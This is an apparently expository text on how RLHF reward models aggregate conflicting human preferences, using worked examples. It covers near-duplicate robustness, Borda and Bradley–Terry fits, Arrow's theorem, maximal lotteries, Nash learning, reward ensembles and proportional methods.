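Adding B′ reverses the order of A and B, although nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C. A won 7 comparisons and B won 6 before B′ was added, but now B wins 11 and A wins 9. The order also reverses in a standard reward model, which ranks outcomes by Borda score under ideal conditions. A's fitted score was 0.30 points above B's and is now about 0.47 points below it.

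B gains because it wins all five comparisons with B′, while A wins only two. If people picked B over B′ only half the time, B would have 8.5 wins to A's 9, and A would stay first. B overtakes A once people pick it over B′ more than 60% of the time. With enough versions of B, A loses first place even if people can't tell the versions apart. With three versions of B in the set, A ties with all of them, and with four it falls behind.

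Near-duplicates are common when a language model writes the candidates, because models tend to produce a few distinct answers in many wordings. As Halpern and colleagues explain, developers can often find and merge exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to handle. The number of wordings of an answer in the data depends largely on how the developer sampled and filtered the model's output, and may have little to do with how much people like the answer. Someone who wanted to promote an answer could also deliberately add slightly worse versions of it.

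In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) define a training method as robust to near-duplicates if it meets two conditions for any tolerance, however small. When a new outcome is similar enough to an existing one, the two must get scores within that tolerance of each other, and adding the new outcome must not move any existing score by more than the tolerance. They prove that the standard Bradley–Terry fit isn't robust in this sense.

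Their alternative gives each outcome a weight, so that a cluster of near-duplicates counts for about as much as a single outcome. Each outcome is a point in a space. For a text, the point is its embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes to represent it. An outcome's weight w is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. The method multiplies the loss for each comparison by the weights of both outcomes, and the fitted scores then follow a weighted version of the Borda score:

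weighted Borda score of X = Σ w(Y) × p(X over Y)

The sum includes X itself, with p set to ½.

Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the weights with a square whose sides have length 1. Candidates at the corners (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1) get weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth candidate at (0.9,1), a near-duplicate of the third, lowers the first two weights only a little, to 0.34 and 0.24. The third candidate's weight falls to 0.025 and its near-duplicate gets 0.395. Their combined weight of 0.42 is slightly more than the third candidate had alone, but much less than double.

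In the five-person example, let A and C each have a third of the weight, and let B and B′ share the remaining third equally. If people are evenly split between B and B′, A scores 0.63 and B scores 0.57, as they would without B′. But if all five people prefer B to B′, B scores 0.65 and still overtakes A. With the weights, B overtakes A once more than 90% of people prefer B to B′, compared with 60% without them, and here everyone does. This doesn't contradict the theorem that the weighted fit is robust, because the theorem assumes that people's choices between two outcomes approach an even split as the outcomes become more similar. People who can always spot the better of two nearly identical answers don't fit that assumption.

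Procaccia and colleagues also tried both methods on descriptions of Paris. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who valued food, art and romance differently. After standard training, descriptions about romance had the highest average score. When the researchers added near-duplicates and trained again, descriptions about art came first. The weighted method gave roughly the same averages both times. The experiment shows that near-duplicates can change the result in a realistic pipeline, but the researchers added them deliberately and draw no conclusion about how common they are in real training data.

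The weighted method also depends on how the developer measures similarity. Two medical answers that differ only by the word "not" give opposite advice but might have similar embeddings, in which case the method would treat them as near-duplicates. The developer must also choose the boundaries of the space. If the square in the illustration had sides of length 2 and the three original candidates stayed in place, the weight of the candidate at (1,1) would rise from 0.375 to about 0.72, because it would be nearest to most of the added space. Procaccia and colleagues report similar results for several choices of space in the Paris experiment. But as Halpern and colleagues point out, the guarantee holds only relative to the chosen geometry, so developers still have to decide which answers count as close, even though they no longer have to find duplicates.

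### Comparing some pairs more often than others

The link between fitted scores and Borda scores also depends on how often people compare each pair. Let n(X,Y) be the number of comparisons between X and Y. Repeating the calculation behind the Borda theorem with these numbers gives, for each outcome X,

Σ n(X,Y) × σ(r(X) − r(Y)) = Σ n(X,Y) × p(X over Y)

where both sums run over the other outcomes Y. The fit still gets every outcome's total wins right, but the totals now depend on which opponents each outcome faced.

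If the developer draws both outcomes in each comparison independently from the same pool, every outcome has the same mix of opponents, even when some outcomes are more common in the pool than others. The fitted order then matches the order of the Borda scores for that mix. In the five-person example, A's only advantage over B is that it does better against C, so A ranks first only if C makes up more than a fifth of the pool. It therefore takes four indistinguishable versions of B to put B ahead, which cuts C's share to a sixth.

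When the developer chooses pairs in some other way, two outcomes can be compared with different mixes of alternatives, and the proof of the Borda theorem no longer works. Suppose annotators compare A with B three times as often as they compare either with C, perhaps because the developer regards A and B as the serious contenders. B then scores about 0.12 points higher than A. The two tie if annotators compare them exactly twice as often as the other pairs. Or suppose the developer stops asking about A and C because all five people prefer A to C. B then comes first, and A and C get the same score.

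If the Bradley–Terry model were true of the population, uneven sampling would do no harm, given enough data. Every share p(X over Y) would match what the gap between the true scores predicts, and those scores would satisfy the equation for any values of n. The ranking depends on n only when no set of scores fits all the shares. According to *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, an earlier proof by Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia that the fit can violate majority preferences relied heavily on uneven sampling. In the original five-person example, the fit violates them even with equal sampling.

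Real preference data are usually uneven because annotators choose between answers to the same question, so n is zero for any two answers to different questions. Their scores can be compared only because the reward model uses the same formula for every answer.

### A shared formula can overrule everyone

With free scores and equal sampling, the Bradley–Terry fit respects unanimous preferences, as the Borda rule does. But a reward model also has to score answers that nobody has compared, so it computes scores from features of the answer. The simplest kind is a linear reward, a weighted sum of features like the one for the Moral Machine's dilemmas:

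r(X) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are X's features, and θ₁, θ₂ and so on are weights that apply to every outcome. A developer gets a model of this form by keeping a language model's embeddings fixed and training only a final layer on top.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that the best-fitting linear reward can rank Y above X even when every person prefers X to Y. The proof covers a broad class of losses that includes Bradley–Terry. It assumes that each person's ranking follows a linear formula and that the developer has everyone's complete ranking, so the reversal can't be caused by nonlinear preferences or missing data.

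The construction starts with three answers, U, V and W, and two groups that rank them in opposite orders. Suppose the two features are detail and warmth, with zero as the average amount of each. Two of the three people give detail a weight of 1 and warmth a weight of 3. The third dislikes detail, with a weight of −1, and doesn't care about warmth.

| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Value to the first two people | Value to the third person |
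|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 |
| V | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 |
| W | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| W′ | −0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

The first fit leaves out W′. The first two people rank U over V over W, and the third has the reverse order, so every pair splits 2 to 1. The best-fitting scores are evenly spaced, at 0.94 for U, 0.47 for V and 0 for W. U has one more unit of detail than V, while V has one more unit of detail and one more of warmth than W. Because the two gaps in score are equal, warmth must have a weight of zero and detail a weight of 0.47.

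The construction then adds a near-duplicate of each answer. Each near-duplicate is slightly less detailed than its original, and W′ is also slightly warmer. All three people prefer W′ to W, the first two because it is warmer and the third because it is less detailed. But the fitted reward gives detail a positive weight and warmth very little, so it ranks W above W′. The new comparisons barely change these weights as long as the near-duplicates are close enough to the originals.

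Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note that the published proof gives incorrect weights for one group, but that the error can be fixed. The weights in the table, 1 and 3, produce the required ranking.

W and W′ differ so little that reversing them raises the loss for that pair by only about 0.3% compared with a tie. Giving warmth enough weight to correct the mistake would make the fit worse on the much larger differences between U, V and W. If all three people had the same preferences, this tradeoff wouldn't arise, because making all the correct gaps larger would keep reducing the loss. Disagreement limits the gaps, since widening one increases the loss from anyone who holds the opposite view.

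Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, liken this limit to a finite budget. Comparisons that are common or involve large differences in features have the most influence on how the fit allocates it. They show that an explicit limit on the weights can cause the same problem with only one person. Suppose she gives detail a weight of 0.1 and warmth a weight of 1, but the answers in the data differ mainly in detail. If the overall size of the weights is fixed, the fit puts nearly all the weight on detail and can reverse her choice between two similar answers.

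Training on majority labels doesn't solve the problem. A second theorem in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* shows that any method that produces a linear ranking from majority preferences alone will sometimes reverse a unanimous preference. Majority labels don't record the size of the majority, so when such a method can't satisfy every majority, it may override a unanimous one.

### Larger models, different data and other rules

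A more flexible reward function can still fail. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree. For a polynomial of degree d in two features, they construct d(d + 1) + 2 outcomes, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. That many outcomes fully constrain the best-fitting polynomial, which then reverses a unanimous preference between two outcomes that are close together. A similar construction works for small neural networks with one hidden layer and a limit on the size of their parameters, and three people are enough in both cases.

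These are worst cases. The proofs show that for each degree or width, some data make the best fit go wrong, but they don't show how often real data look like that. For any fixed set of outcomes, a flexible enough function can give each outcome whatever score it needs, and the fitted ranking then respects unanimous preferences again if people compare all pairs equally often. With many annotators, complete agreement on a pair is also unlikely. Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more when a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, replace the annotators. A reward model could then give a higher score to an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic.

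They also find conditions under which linear rewards respect unanimity. If each comparison is drawn as an arrow from one answer's features to the other's, the arrows in their idealized setting all have the same length and point equally often in every direction, so no feature dominates the data. Fitting with the Bradley–Terry loss then gives weights that point in the same direction as the result of scaling each person's weights to the same overall size and averaging them. So if everyone prefers X to Y, the fitted reward also ranks X above Y.

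In the example with three people, this average is about −0.12 for detail and 0.63 for warmth, which correctly ranks W′ above W. But it also ranks V above U, although two of the three people prefer U. Dong and colleagues credit Hollender and Kraiczy with a reweighting that protects majority preferences as well as unanimous ones. But the theorem covers only unanimous preferences, and Hollender and Kraiczy show that the ranking can still go against a majority. Developers can't cover every direction equally with real text, though they could choose or reweight comparisons to get closer.

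*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proposes replacing the loss with a rule that fills the ranking from the top. For each place, the rule considers the outcomes that some linear reward could put there without reversing a unanimous preference, and chooses the one that beats the most others by majority vote. Any ranking it returns respects unanimous preferences, and it matches the majority's ranking whenever there is one that a linear reward can produce. But if people's rankings don't follow linear formulas, there may be no linear reward that respects every unanimous preference, and then the rule returns nothing.

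Nasipuri and colleagues avoid that assumption by letting each outcome's score depart from the linear formula by its own adjustment, e:

r(X) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + e(X)

The method minimizes the total adjustment needed to satisfy every unanimous preference and the majority preferences. If majority preferences form cycles, it drops some of them to break the cycles, but it never drops a unanimous one. The size of the adjustment measures how far people's preferences are from anything the features can express. Each adjustment applies to one particular answer, so it can't be used to score new answers. A second version therefore also penalizes the linear part for the comparisons it gets wrong, and the developer uses only that part.

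### How often it happens

Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often linear rewards reverse preferences in data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for groups of people discussing a contested topic. In each of 2,710 cases, five people had ranked four statements. The researchers repeatedly sampled 500 cases, represented each statement by 768 features from a fixed language model, and fitted the rewards.

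| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Smallest total adjustment | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Adjustment plus a penalty for mistakes | 0.44% | 1.72% |

Roughly a quarter of the majority preferences were unanimous, so in a typical sample the Bradley–Terry fit reversed about 17 of some 760 unanimous preferences. Reversals therefore occur outside specially constructed examples, though not often. The 22.71% figure is much larger, but part of it is expected because the method tends towards the Borda order and can overrule majorities even with free scores.

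The comparison favours the new methods because they directly minimize adjustments or mistakes on these preferences, and the percentages describe the same statements used for fitting. A method that makes fewer mistakes on those statements might not make fewer on new ones.

The number of features also matters. Nasipuri and colleagues prove that a linear reward can produce any ranking if the number of outcomes is at most one more than the number of features and the features aren't specially aligned. With 768 features, that covers up to 769 statements, but each sample had 2,000. Developers often train the embeddings along with the final layer, which makes the reward model much more flexible than the one in this experiment. They also train on far more answers. The 2.24% is therefore only weak evidence of how often a full-sized reward model contradicts a preference that everyone shares.

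### Which answers the model can tell apart

A reward model must give two answers the same score if their features are identical, so the choice of features can also determine which outcome ranks first. Suppose the features in the five-person example don't distinguish A from C. B wins 60% of its comparisons with each of them, so B ranks first. If the features instead don't distinguish B from C, A ranks first, because it wins 40% of its comparisons with B and 100% with C, an average of 70%.

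Richer features would avoid these mergers, but Dong and colleagues show that they can expose conflicts that no set of scores can resolve. They compare a reward model's loss with the lowest loss possible for a model that knows the exact share for every pair, and split the difference into two parts:

excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

The embedding loss comes from treating different answers as the same. The agreement cost comes from fitting one score per answer to preferences that remain inconsistent after the features have merged some answers.

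Their example uses the two-to-one majority cycle among X, Y and Z from the earlier three-person example. If the model's only input is a feature that X and Z share, it has to give them the same score, and the excess loss is all embedding loss. With a second feature, the model can distinguish all three answers, but no scores can fit the cycle, so the excess loss is all agreement cost. The total excess loss is the same in both cases because the best scores predict an even split for every pair.

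Dong and colleagues tested this on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgements of chatbot answers. As they increased the number of features, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. Adding features to a model while keeping its old ones can't raise the lowest total it can reach, because the model can still produce all the scores it could produce before. When the measured total rises, the cause must be imperfect fitting or some limit on the scores. Dong and colleagues also show that training the features and the scores together isn't guaranteed to find the best balance.

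A low agreement cost can also be misleading, because it may mean only that the features don't capture the disagreement. In the five-person example, if the features don't distinguish B from C, the model can fit the remaining data perfectly with one score for A and another for both B and C. The agreement cost is then zero, but the model ranks A above B although three of the five people prefer B to A.

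## What should a system do when majority preferences run in a circle?

When three equal groups form a majority cycle, no outcome has a better claim than the others. When the groups differ in size, common rules do pick winners, but they pick different ones. Suppose 100 people rank three outcomes as follows:

| Ranking | People |
|---|---|
| X–Y–Z | 25 |
| Y–Z–X | 40 |
| Z–X–Y | 35 |

The first and third groups, 60 people in total, prefer X to Y. The first and second, 65 people, prefer Y to Z, and the second and third, 75 people, prefer Z to X. Whichever outcome a system picks, at least 60 people prefer the same alternative to it.

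The Borda score ranks Z first because Z wins the most comparisons overall. Z wins 110 (75 against X and 35 against Y), Y wins 105 (40 against X and 65 against Z), and X wins 85 (60 against Y and 25 against Z). A standard reward model would therefore also rank Z first under ideal conditions.

The Kemeny rule, which overrules as few individual judgements as possible, puts Y first. The ranking Y–Z–X overrules the 60 people who prefer X to Y, the 35 who prefer Z to Y and the 25 who prefer X to Z, a total of 120 judgements. Z–X–Y overrules 130, and every other ranking overrules at least 150. In effect, the rule breaks the cycle by dropping the smallest majority, the one for X over Y.

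A third method picks an outcome at random, with probabilities that come from a game. Two players each secretly name an outcome. If they name different ones, the player whose outcome the majority prefers gains the margin in points, and the other player loses the same number, which makes the game zero-sum. X beats Y by 60 − 40 = 20 points, Y beats Z by 30, and Z beats X by 50, so the game is like rock-paper-scissors with unequal prizes. An opponent can exploit a player who always names the same outcome, so a good player varies the choice at random. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities for this choice with which a player never loses points on average, whatever the opponent does.

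Let x, y and z be the probabilities of naming X, Y and Z. The player's average gain is

- 50z − 20y against an opponent who names X
- 20x − 30z against an opponent who names Y
- 30y − 50x against an opponent who names Z

None of these may be negative, and that is possible only if all three are zero. So y is 2.5 times z, and x is 1.5 times z. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the lottery chooses X with probability 0.3, Y with 0.5 and Z with 0.2.

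Z, the Borda winner, is therefore the least likely choice. In a three-way cycle, each outcome's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Z's large win over X gives it a high Borda score, but in the game it also makes Z an attractive choice for the opponent. Y is the best response to Z, so Y's probability goes up.

### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that every rule for combining people's rankings has to give something up. As Conitzer and colleagues explain, he required four things of a rule when there are three or more outcomes:

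- It works for any collection of individual rankings.
- It produces a complete and transitive collective ranking.
- If everyone prefers X to Y, it ranks X above Y.
- Its order of X and Y depends only on how each person ranks X against Y. This is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The only rules that meet all four are dictatorships, in which one particular person's preferences always become the collective ones.

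| Rule | Result for the 100 people | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair | A cycle | Transitivity |
| Borda | Z–Y–X | Independence |
| Kemeny | Y–Z–X | Independence |
| Maximal lottery | X 0.3, Y 0.5, Z 0.2 | A single ranking |

To see how the Borda rule violates independence, suppose the 35 people with the ranking Z–X–Y move X to the bottom. Nobody has changed their mind about Y and Z, but Y now wins 35 more comparisons with X. Its total rises to 140 while Z's stays at 110, so Y moves above Z. According to *Aggregation*, the Borda rule satisfies a weaker form of independence, in which the group's ordering of two outcomes may also depend on how many others each person ranks between them. In this example, the number of outcomes between Y and Z fell from one to zero for 35 people.

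The Kemeny rule currently ranks Y above X. If everyone moved Z to the bottom and kept their order of X and Y, the rule would rank X above Y, because 60 people prefer X to Y.

Majority voting could meet the other requirements if it didn't have to meet the first. For example, if the outcomes lie along a line from cautious to bold and everyone prefers outcomes nearer their own favourite, majority preferences can't form a cycle. But a developer can't control whether people's preferences fit this pattern.

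The lottery doesn't rank X, Y and Z, so it can't rank them wrongly. It also keeps some independence, since removing an outcome that has no chance of being chosen leaves the probabilities unchanged. Removing one that could be chosen can change them a lot. Without X, for example, the lottery would always choose Y. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a proof that maximal lotteries are the only random rule that satisfies Arrow's main requirements, as adapted to lotteries.

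### Training a language model towards the lottery

A computer can quickly find the maximal lottery for a short list of outcomes by linear programming. A language model has too many possible answers to list, so developers need a way to approximate the lottery through training.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposed replacing the reward model with a preference model. A reward model scores one answer at a time, while a preference model takes two answers to a prompt and estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. It can represent a cycle because its three estimates for X, Y and Z don't have to fit a single set of scores. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, it also learns the true share of people who prefer each answer in a pair, regardless of how often that pair is compared. Uneven sampling can change the ranking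 from a Bradley–Terry fit, but it wouldn't change these estimates. With limited data, the estimates for rarely compared answers will still be worse.

The language model then plays the game. Let π be its policy, meaning the probabilities with which it gives each answer, and let π′ be an opponent's policy. Training looks for the π that achieves

max over π of the min over π′ of P(an answer from π is preferred to an answer from π′)

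Such a policy wins at least half the time, even against its strongest opponent. Two players who both use it are in a Nash equilibrium, so neither can do better by changing strategy. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this policy is the maximal lottery, provided people who are indifferent between two answers pick each one equally often.

Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, approaches the equilibrium in small steps. In each round, the opponent is a blend of the current model and the original one, and the new policy follows the rule

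new probability of an answer ∝ opponent's probability of it × e^(η × its chance of beating the opponent)

where η sets the size of the step. Suppose the original model gives X, Y and Z equally often. Against this mix, X wins 45% of the time, Y about 52% and Z about 53%, so the first step raises Z the most, as the Borda score would. But as Z becomes more common, Y does better because it beats Z, and then X does better because it beats Y. At 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, all three win exactly half the time and none has an advantage.

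Simpler algorithms can keep circling the maximal lottery without reaching it. Nash-MD converges to an equilibrium because it blends the current model with the original one at each step, which always pulls it towards the original. Munos and colleagues prove that its distance from this equilibrium is at most a constant divided by the number of rounds, in an idealized setting where each answer's probability can change separately. The equilibrium is for a game that penalizes moving away from the original model, so it is usually close to the maximal lottery only when the penalty is small.

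Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B, the small model they had also trained with a standard reward model. They simulated three equal groups whose rankings of red, green and blue produced a majority cycle. A model trained with a related self-play method named each colour about a third of the time, while one trained with the standard method always named green. Green had no more support than red or blue, so the choice of green was an accident of training. On the earlier five-person example, the self-play model almost always named B, the Condorcet winner, where standard training had led to A. The colour cycle was perfectly balanced, so the experiment didn't test whether training can reach unequal probabilities such as 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2.

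Munos and colleagues tried a more realistic task, summarizing online posts. Google's PaLM 2 Large judged the results and chose the best Nash-MD model's summaries over those of a model trained by standard RLHF about 60% of the time. The best versions blended in a little of the original model, and they beat both pure self-play and training against the original model alone. Munos and colleagues warn that the comparison with RLHF isn't quite fair, because the preference model and the reward model may differ in quality. The comparison also doesn't show whether the method handles cycles well, since a method can produce better summaries even when the preferences contain no cycles.

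### Reasons to choose at random

The main argument for the lottery is that every fixed choice loses to some other outcome by a clear majority. If the system always picks Y, 60 people would prefer X. If it uses the lottery, no other outcome or mix of outcomes wins more than half of its comparisons with the lottery on average. When there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery chooses it with certainty, so the system randomizes only when there isn't one.

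Randomizing also allows a rule to satisfy two desirable properties at once. Population-consistency requires that if two separate groups would each choose the same thing, the combined group chooses it too. Cloning-consistency requires that duplicates of one outcome don't affect the chances of the others. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) proves that no rule without randomization satisfies both. Maximal lotteries do, and according to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), they are the only method that satisfies population-consistency together with a stronger version of cloning-consistency.

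Suppose someone adds Y′, a duplicate of Y, and all 100 people rank it directly below Y. The lottery's probabilities for X, Y and Z stay the same, and Y′ gets zero. The Borda winner changes from Z to Y, because Y gains 100 wins over Y′ and now leads Z by 205 to 145.

The lottery can also be less sensitive to small changes in a population. If three of the people with the ranking Z–X–Y switched to Y–Z–X, the Borda winner would change from Z to Y, but the lottery's probabilities for X, Y and Z would move only from 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.36, 0.5 and 0.14. Munos and colleagues make a similar argument with another three-way cycle, where a tiny change in the size of one group completely changes what standard training produces. This stability depends on the cycle. With only two outcomes and a 51 to 49 split, the lottery always picks the first, and a shift of two people reverses the result.

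Language models already choose their words partly at random, so choosing an answer by lottery wouldn't require a new kind of system. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that randomness can make answers to controversial questions fairer, because any single answer leaves out relevant considerations on one side. A lottery works best for a system that answers many people.

### Objections to the lottery

Choosing at random means that people in identical situations can be treated differently for no reason. That hardly matters when a chatbot names a favourite colour, but it matters when two patients with the same condition ask whether to have an operation and get opposite advice. Any reason given to one patient would apply equally to the other. The developer could treat people alike by drawing once and using the result for everyone, but then a single random draw would decide every case. *Consistent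 Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) quotes an argument that nothing could be fairer than such a lottery, but that anyone who wanted to use it would first have to consult the public, and perhaps educate it.

The lottery's guarantee also holds only before the draw. If Y is drawn, the 60 people who prefer X to Y still prefer X. They may accept the result because the procedure was fair, but that reason doesn't follow from the majority margins.

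An outcome can also lose probability because people come to like it more. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists this as a known failing of maximal lotteries. Suppose five of the 35 people with the ranking Z–X–Y had started with Z–Y–X. X would then have beaten Y by only 10, and the lottery would have chosen X with probability 0.33. When those five people move X above Y, X's probability falls to 0.30, because X's larger win over Y raises the probability of Z, which beats X.

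People can exploit this kind of effect. If five of the 25 people with the ranking X–Y–Z pretend that theirs is Y–Z–X, the probabilities become 0.3 for X, 0.6 for Y and 0.1 for Z. Their favourite, X, is as likely to be chosen as before, and half the probability of Z, their real last choice, has moved to Y, their second choice. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* notes that randomizing avoids some of the manipulation that affects fixed rules, but this example shows that it doesn't avoid all of it.

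The protection against duplicates is also limited. It covers duplicates that everyone ranks next to the original, but people may not rank real paraphrases that way. Halpern and colleagues point out that a near-duplicate can change the lottery however closely it resembles the original. Suppose 51 of 100 people prefer answer D to answer E, so the lottery always chooses D. Someone then adds D′, a slight rewording of D. If 51 people prefer D′ to D, and 51 prefer E to D′, the three answers form a cycle with equal margins. Each now has a one-third chance of being chosen, including E, which had no chance before. The same thing happens if the majorities are 50.1% instead of 51%. This requires D and E to be nearly tied at the start, but a developer might want the result to be reliable in close contests.

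### Several reward models at once

A system can keep several rankings, each consistent in itself, and give each a weight, instead of reducing the 100 people's preferences to one ranking or one lottery. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) develops a way to learn such a set, or ensemble, of reward models without knowing who made each comparison.

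An ensemble of reward models is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the models that prefer the first equals the share of people who prefer it. For the 100 people, three reward models with the rankings X–Y–Z, Y–Z–X and Z–X–Y and weights of 0.25, 0.40 and 0.35 meet this condition exactly. No other mixture of consistent rankings does, because the shares of people who prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X add up to 2. A consistent ranking can agree with at most two of these three majorities, so every ranking in the mixture must agree with exactly two to reach that total.

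Since more than one mixture usually fits, each reward model may not correspond to a real group of people. Finding a perfect match is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with all the shares known. An approximate match is more practical. If an average squared error of up to ε in the shares is acceptable, an ensemble whose size is proportional to 1/ε is enough, regardless of how many people there are.

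Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues build the ensemble one model at a time. They fit the first reward model to the observed shares and each later one to the remaining errors, recalculating all the weights after each addition. They tested this on four datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair, though in one dataset the annotators were models. They compared the ensembles with the best possible reward model that only picks a winner for each pair. If people split 60 to 40, such a model effectively predicts 100 to 0, so its squared error is at least 0.4² = 0.16. On prompts not used for training, ensembles of two to four reward models already had a lower average error than this benchmark, and using more than about six brought little further improvement.

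The benchmark is fairly easy to beat on mixed opinions because it can never predict a split. A single Bradley–Terry model can predict a 60–40 split. The advantage of an ensemble is that each member has a definite ranking, so a developer can train a separate language model on each one. When reward models ranked 100 answers to each of 50 prompts, members of the same ensemble produced clearly different rankings. The rankings were most alike on the smallest dataset, which consisted of summaries.

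An ensemble can match how people split on every pair of outcomes without matching their first choices. If half a population ranks X over Y over Z and the other half ranks Z over Y over X, every pair splits evenly, so an ensemble that gives all six possible rankings equal weight is perfectly calibrated on pairs. But it puts Y first a third of the time, although nobody ranks Y first. The researchers note that no method can fix this from pairwise data alone.

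The ensemble's members can also hold views that most people reject. The researchers prove that a developer can remove the most extreme members without losing much calibration. They add that on highly contested issues, a neutral answer or a refusal may be better than reproducing public disagreement, though a supposedly neutral answer can also be biased.

### Giving groups weight in proportion to their size

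Another approach is to choose each outcome with a probability equal to the share of people who rank it first, which here means 0.25 for X, 0.40 for Y and 0.35 for Z. This is the same as picking a person at random and following their first choice. But developers usually have only pairwise comparisons, which don't reveal the first-choice shares.

Kim and colleagues work out an upper limit on each share. Everyone who ranks X first must prefer X to every other outcome, so the group can't be larger than X's smallest share in any comparison. For the 100 people, these limits are:

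| Outcome | Shares in its two comparisons | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| X | 60% against Y, 25% against Z | 25% |
| Y | 40% against X, 65% against Z | 40% |
| Z | 75% against X, 35% against Y | 35% |

The method chooses each outcome with a probability proportional to its limit. Here the limits add up to 100% and match the groups exactly. When they add up to more, some groups can get less than their share, but never less than their share divided by the sum of the limits. If every pair splits evenly, all three limits are 50% and each outcome gets a probability of one third. If half the people rank X first in that case, X gets a probability of one third instead of one half, which is two thirds of the group's share.

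Proportional treatment conflicts with majority rule even when there is no cycle. In the five-person example, the method chooses A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6. Any rule that always selects the Condorcet winner would choose B every time, so the two people who prefer A would never get it. Kim and colleagues prove that no method can always select a Condorcet winner and also guarantee every group some fraction of its share. To adjust the balance between these aims, they add a parameter, β, multiply each probability by e^(β × limit), and rescale. In the 100-person example, a β of 10 gives X about 8%, Y 60% and Z 32%, and a very large β always selects Y.

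The test used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. One measure was how often people preferred the method's choice to a film picked at random. The other was how well the method served the group it treated worst, calculated by dividing each film's probability of being chosen by the share of people who ranked it first and taking the lowest result.

| Method | Preferred to a random film | Worst-served group's fraction of its share |
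|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 78% | 0 |
| Nash learning | 77% | 0 |
| Proportional, β = 0 | 60% | 0.49 |

The proportional method guaranteed every group about half its share, but it chose films that people liked less on average. Increasing β raised the win rate to 78% but left the worst-served group with none of its share. The proportional method was also harder to manipulate. A group that misreported its preferences could raise its favourite's probability by an average of 6 percentage points under RLHF, 1 point under Nash learning and less than 0.1 points under the proportional method with a β of 1.

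The results for language models were weaker. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, on simulated preferences among ten colours. With β at zero, the worst-served group got about 9% of its share, compared with essentially nothing under direct preference optimization, a common method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In a test on ordinary instructions, where answers differed in the expertise they assumed, the worst-served group's fraction was 0.14 under the proportional method and 0.13 under the standard one. A language model classified each answer by the group it suited, and its errors may have hidden a real difference.

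### When only one outcome can happen

Mixed policies work best when a system makes the same kind of choice many times. A chatbot can give different answers on different occasions, or several answers at once. Conitzer and colleagues suggest using voting rules that select a small set of answers to represent people's views. If the system could show two of the three outcomes, showing Y and Z would give 75 people their first choice and the other 25 their second.

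A town with money for one hospital can't build 30% of it in one place and 50% in another, so someone has to decide whether to choose the site by lottery. If they do, the maximal lottery and the proportional method still recommend different odds. The choice between them depends on whether the aim is to withstand any majority challenge or to give each group its fair chance.

If drawing lots is unacceptable, a system could choose the most likely outcome instead. Both methods would then select Y, as the Kemeny rule does. But this discards the reason for using either method, since 60 people prefer X to Y and the other groups no longer have any chance of getting their first choice. Y would need a different justification, such as having the most first choices. Z has a case too, because only 25 people rank it last, compared with 35 for Y and 40 for X.

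Looking for another option before settling on a rule may also help. Suppose someone proposes W, and all 100 people rank it second, behind their favourite. W then beats X by 75 to 25, Y by 60 to 40 and Z by 65 to 35. The Borda rule, the Kemeny rule and the maximal lottery would all select W. No method for combining preferences among X, Y and Z could have selected it, because it wasn't one of the outcomes people had compared.

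## What if some people care much more than others?

Most of the rules so far take no account of how strongly people prefer one outcome to another. In the five-person example, suppose each outcome also has a utility for each person, from 0 to 1. The two people with the ranking A–C–B value A at 1, C at 0.5 and B at 0. The three with the ranking B–A–C value B at 1 and C at 0, and they put A somewhere in between. Utilitarian welfare, the sum of everyone's utilities, depends on where:

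| Value of A to the three | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.7 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 3 | 1 |

A has the higher total in the first case and B in the second. The switch happens when the three value A at one third. All five rankings are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only rankings must give the same answer in both, and one of those answers will be wrong by this standard.

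### Why noisy answers don't settle it

People's choices are partly random, and the amount of randomness indicates how strongly they prefer one option to another. In the Bradley–Terry model, a person who picks X over Y nine times out of ten sees a larger difference between them than one who picks X six times out of ten. If a developer could ask one person each question many times, the developer could use the percentages to calculate the gaps between her utilities.

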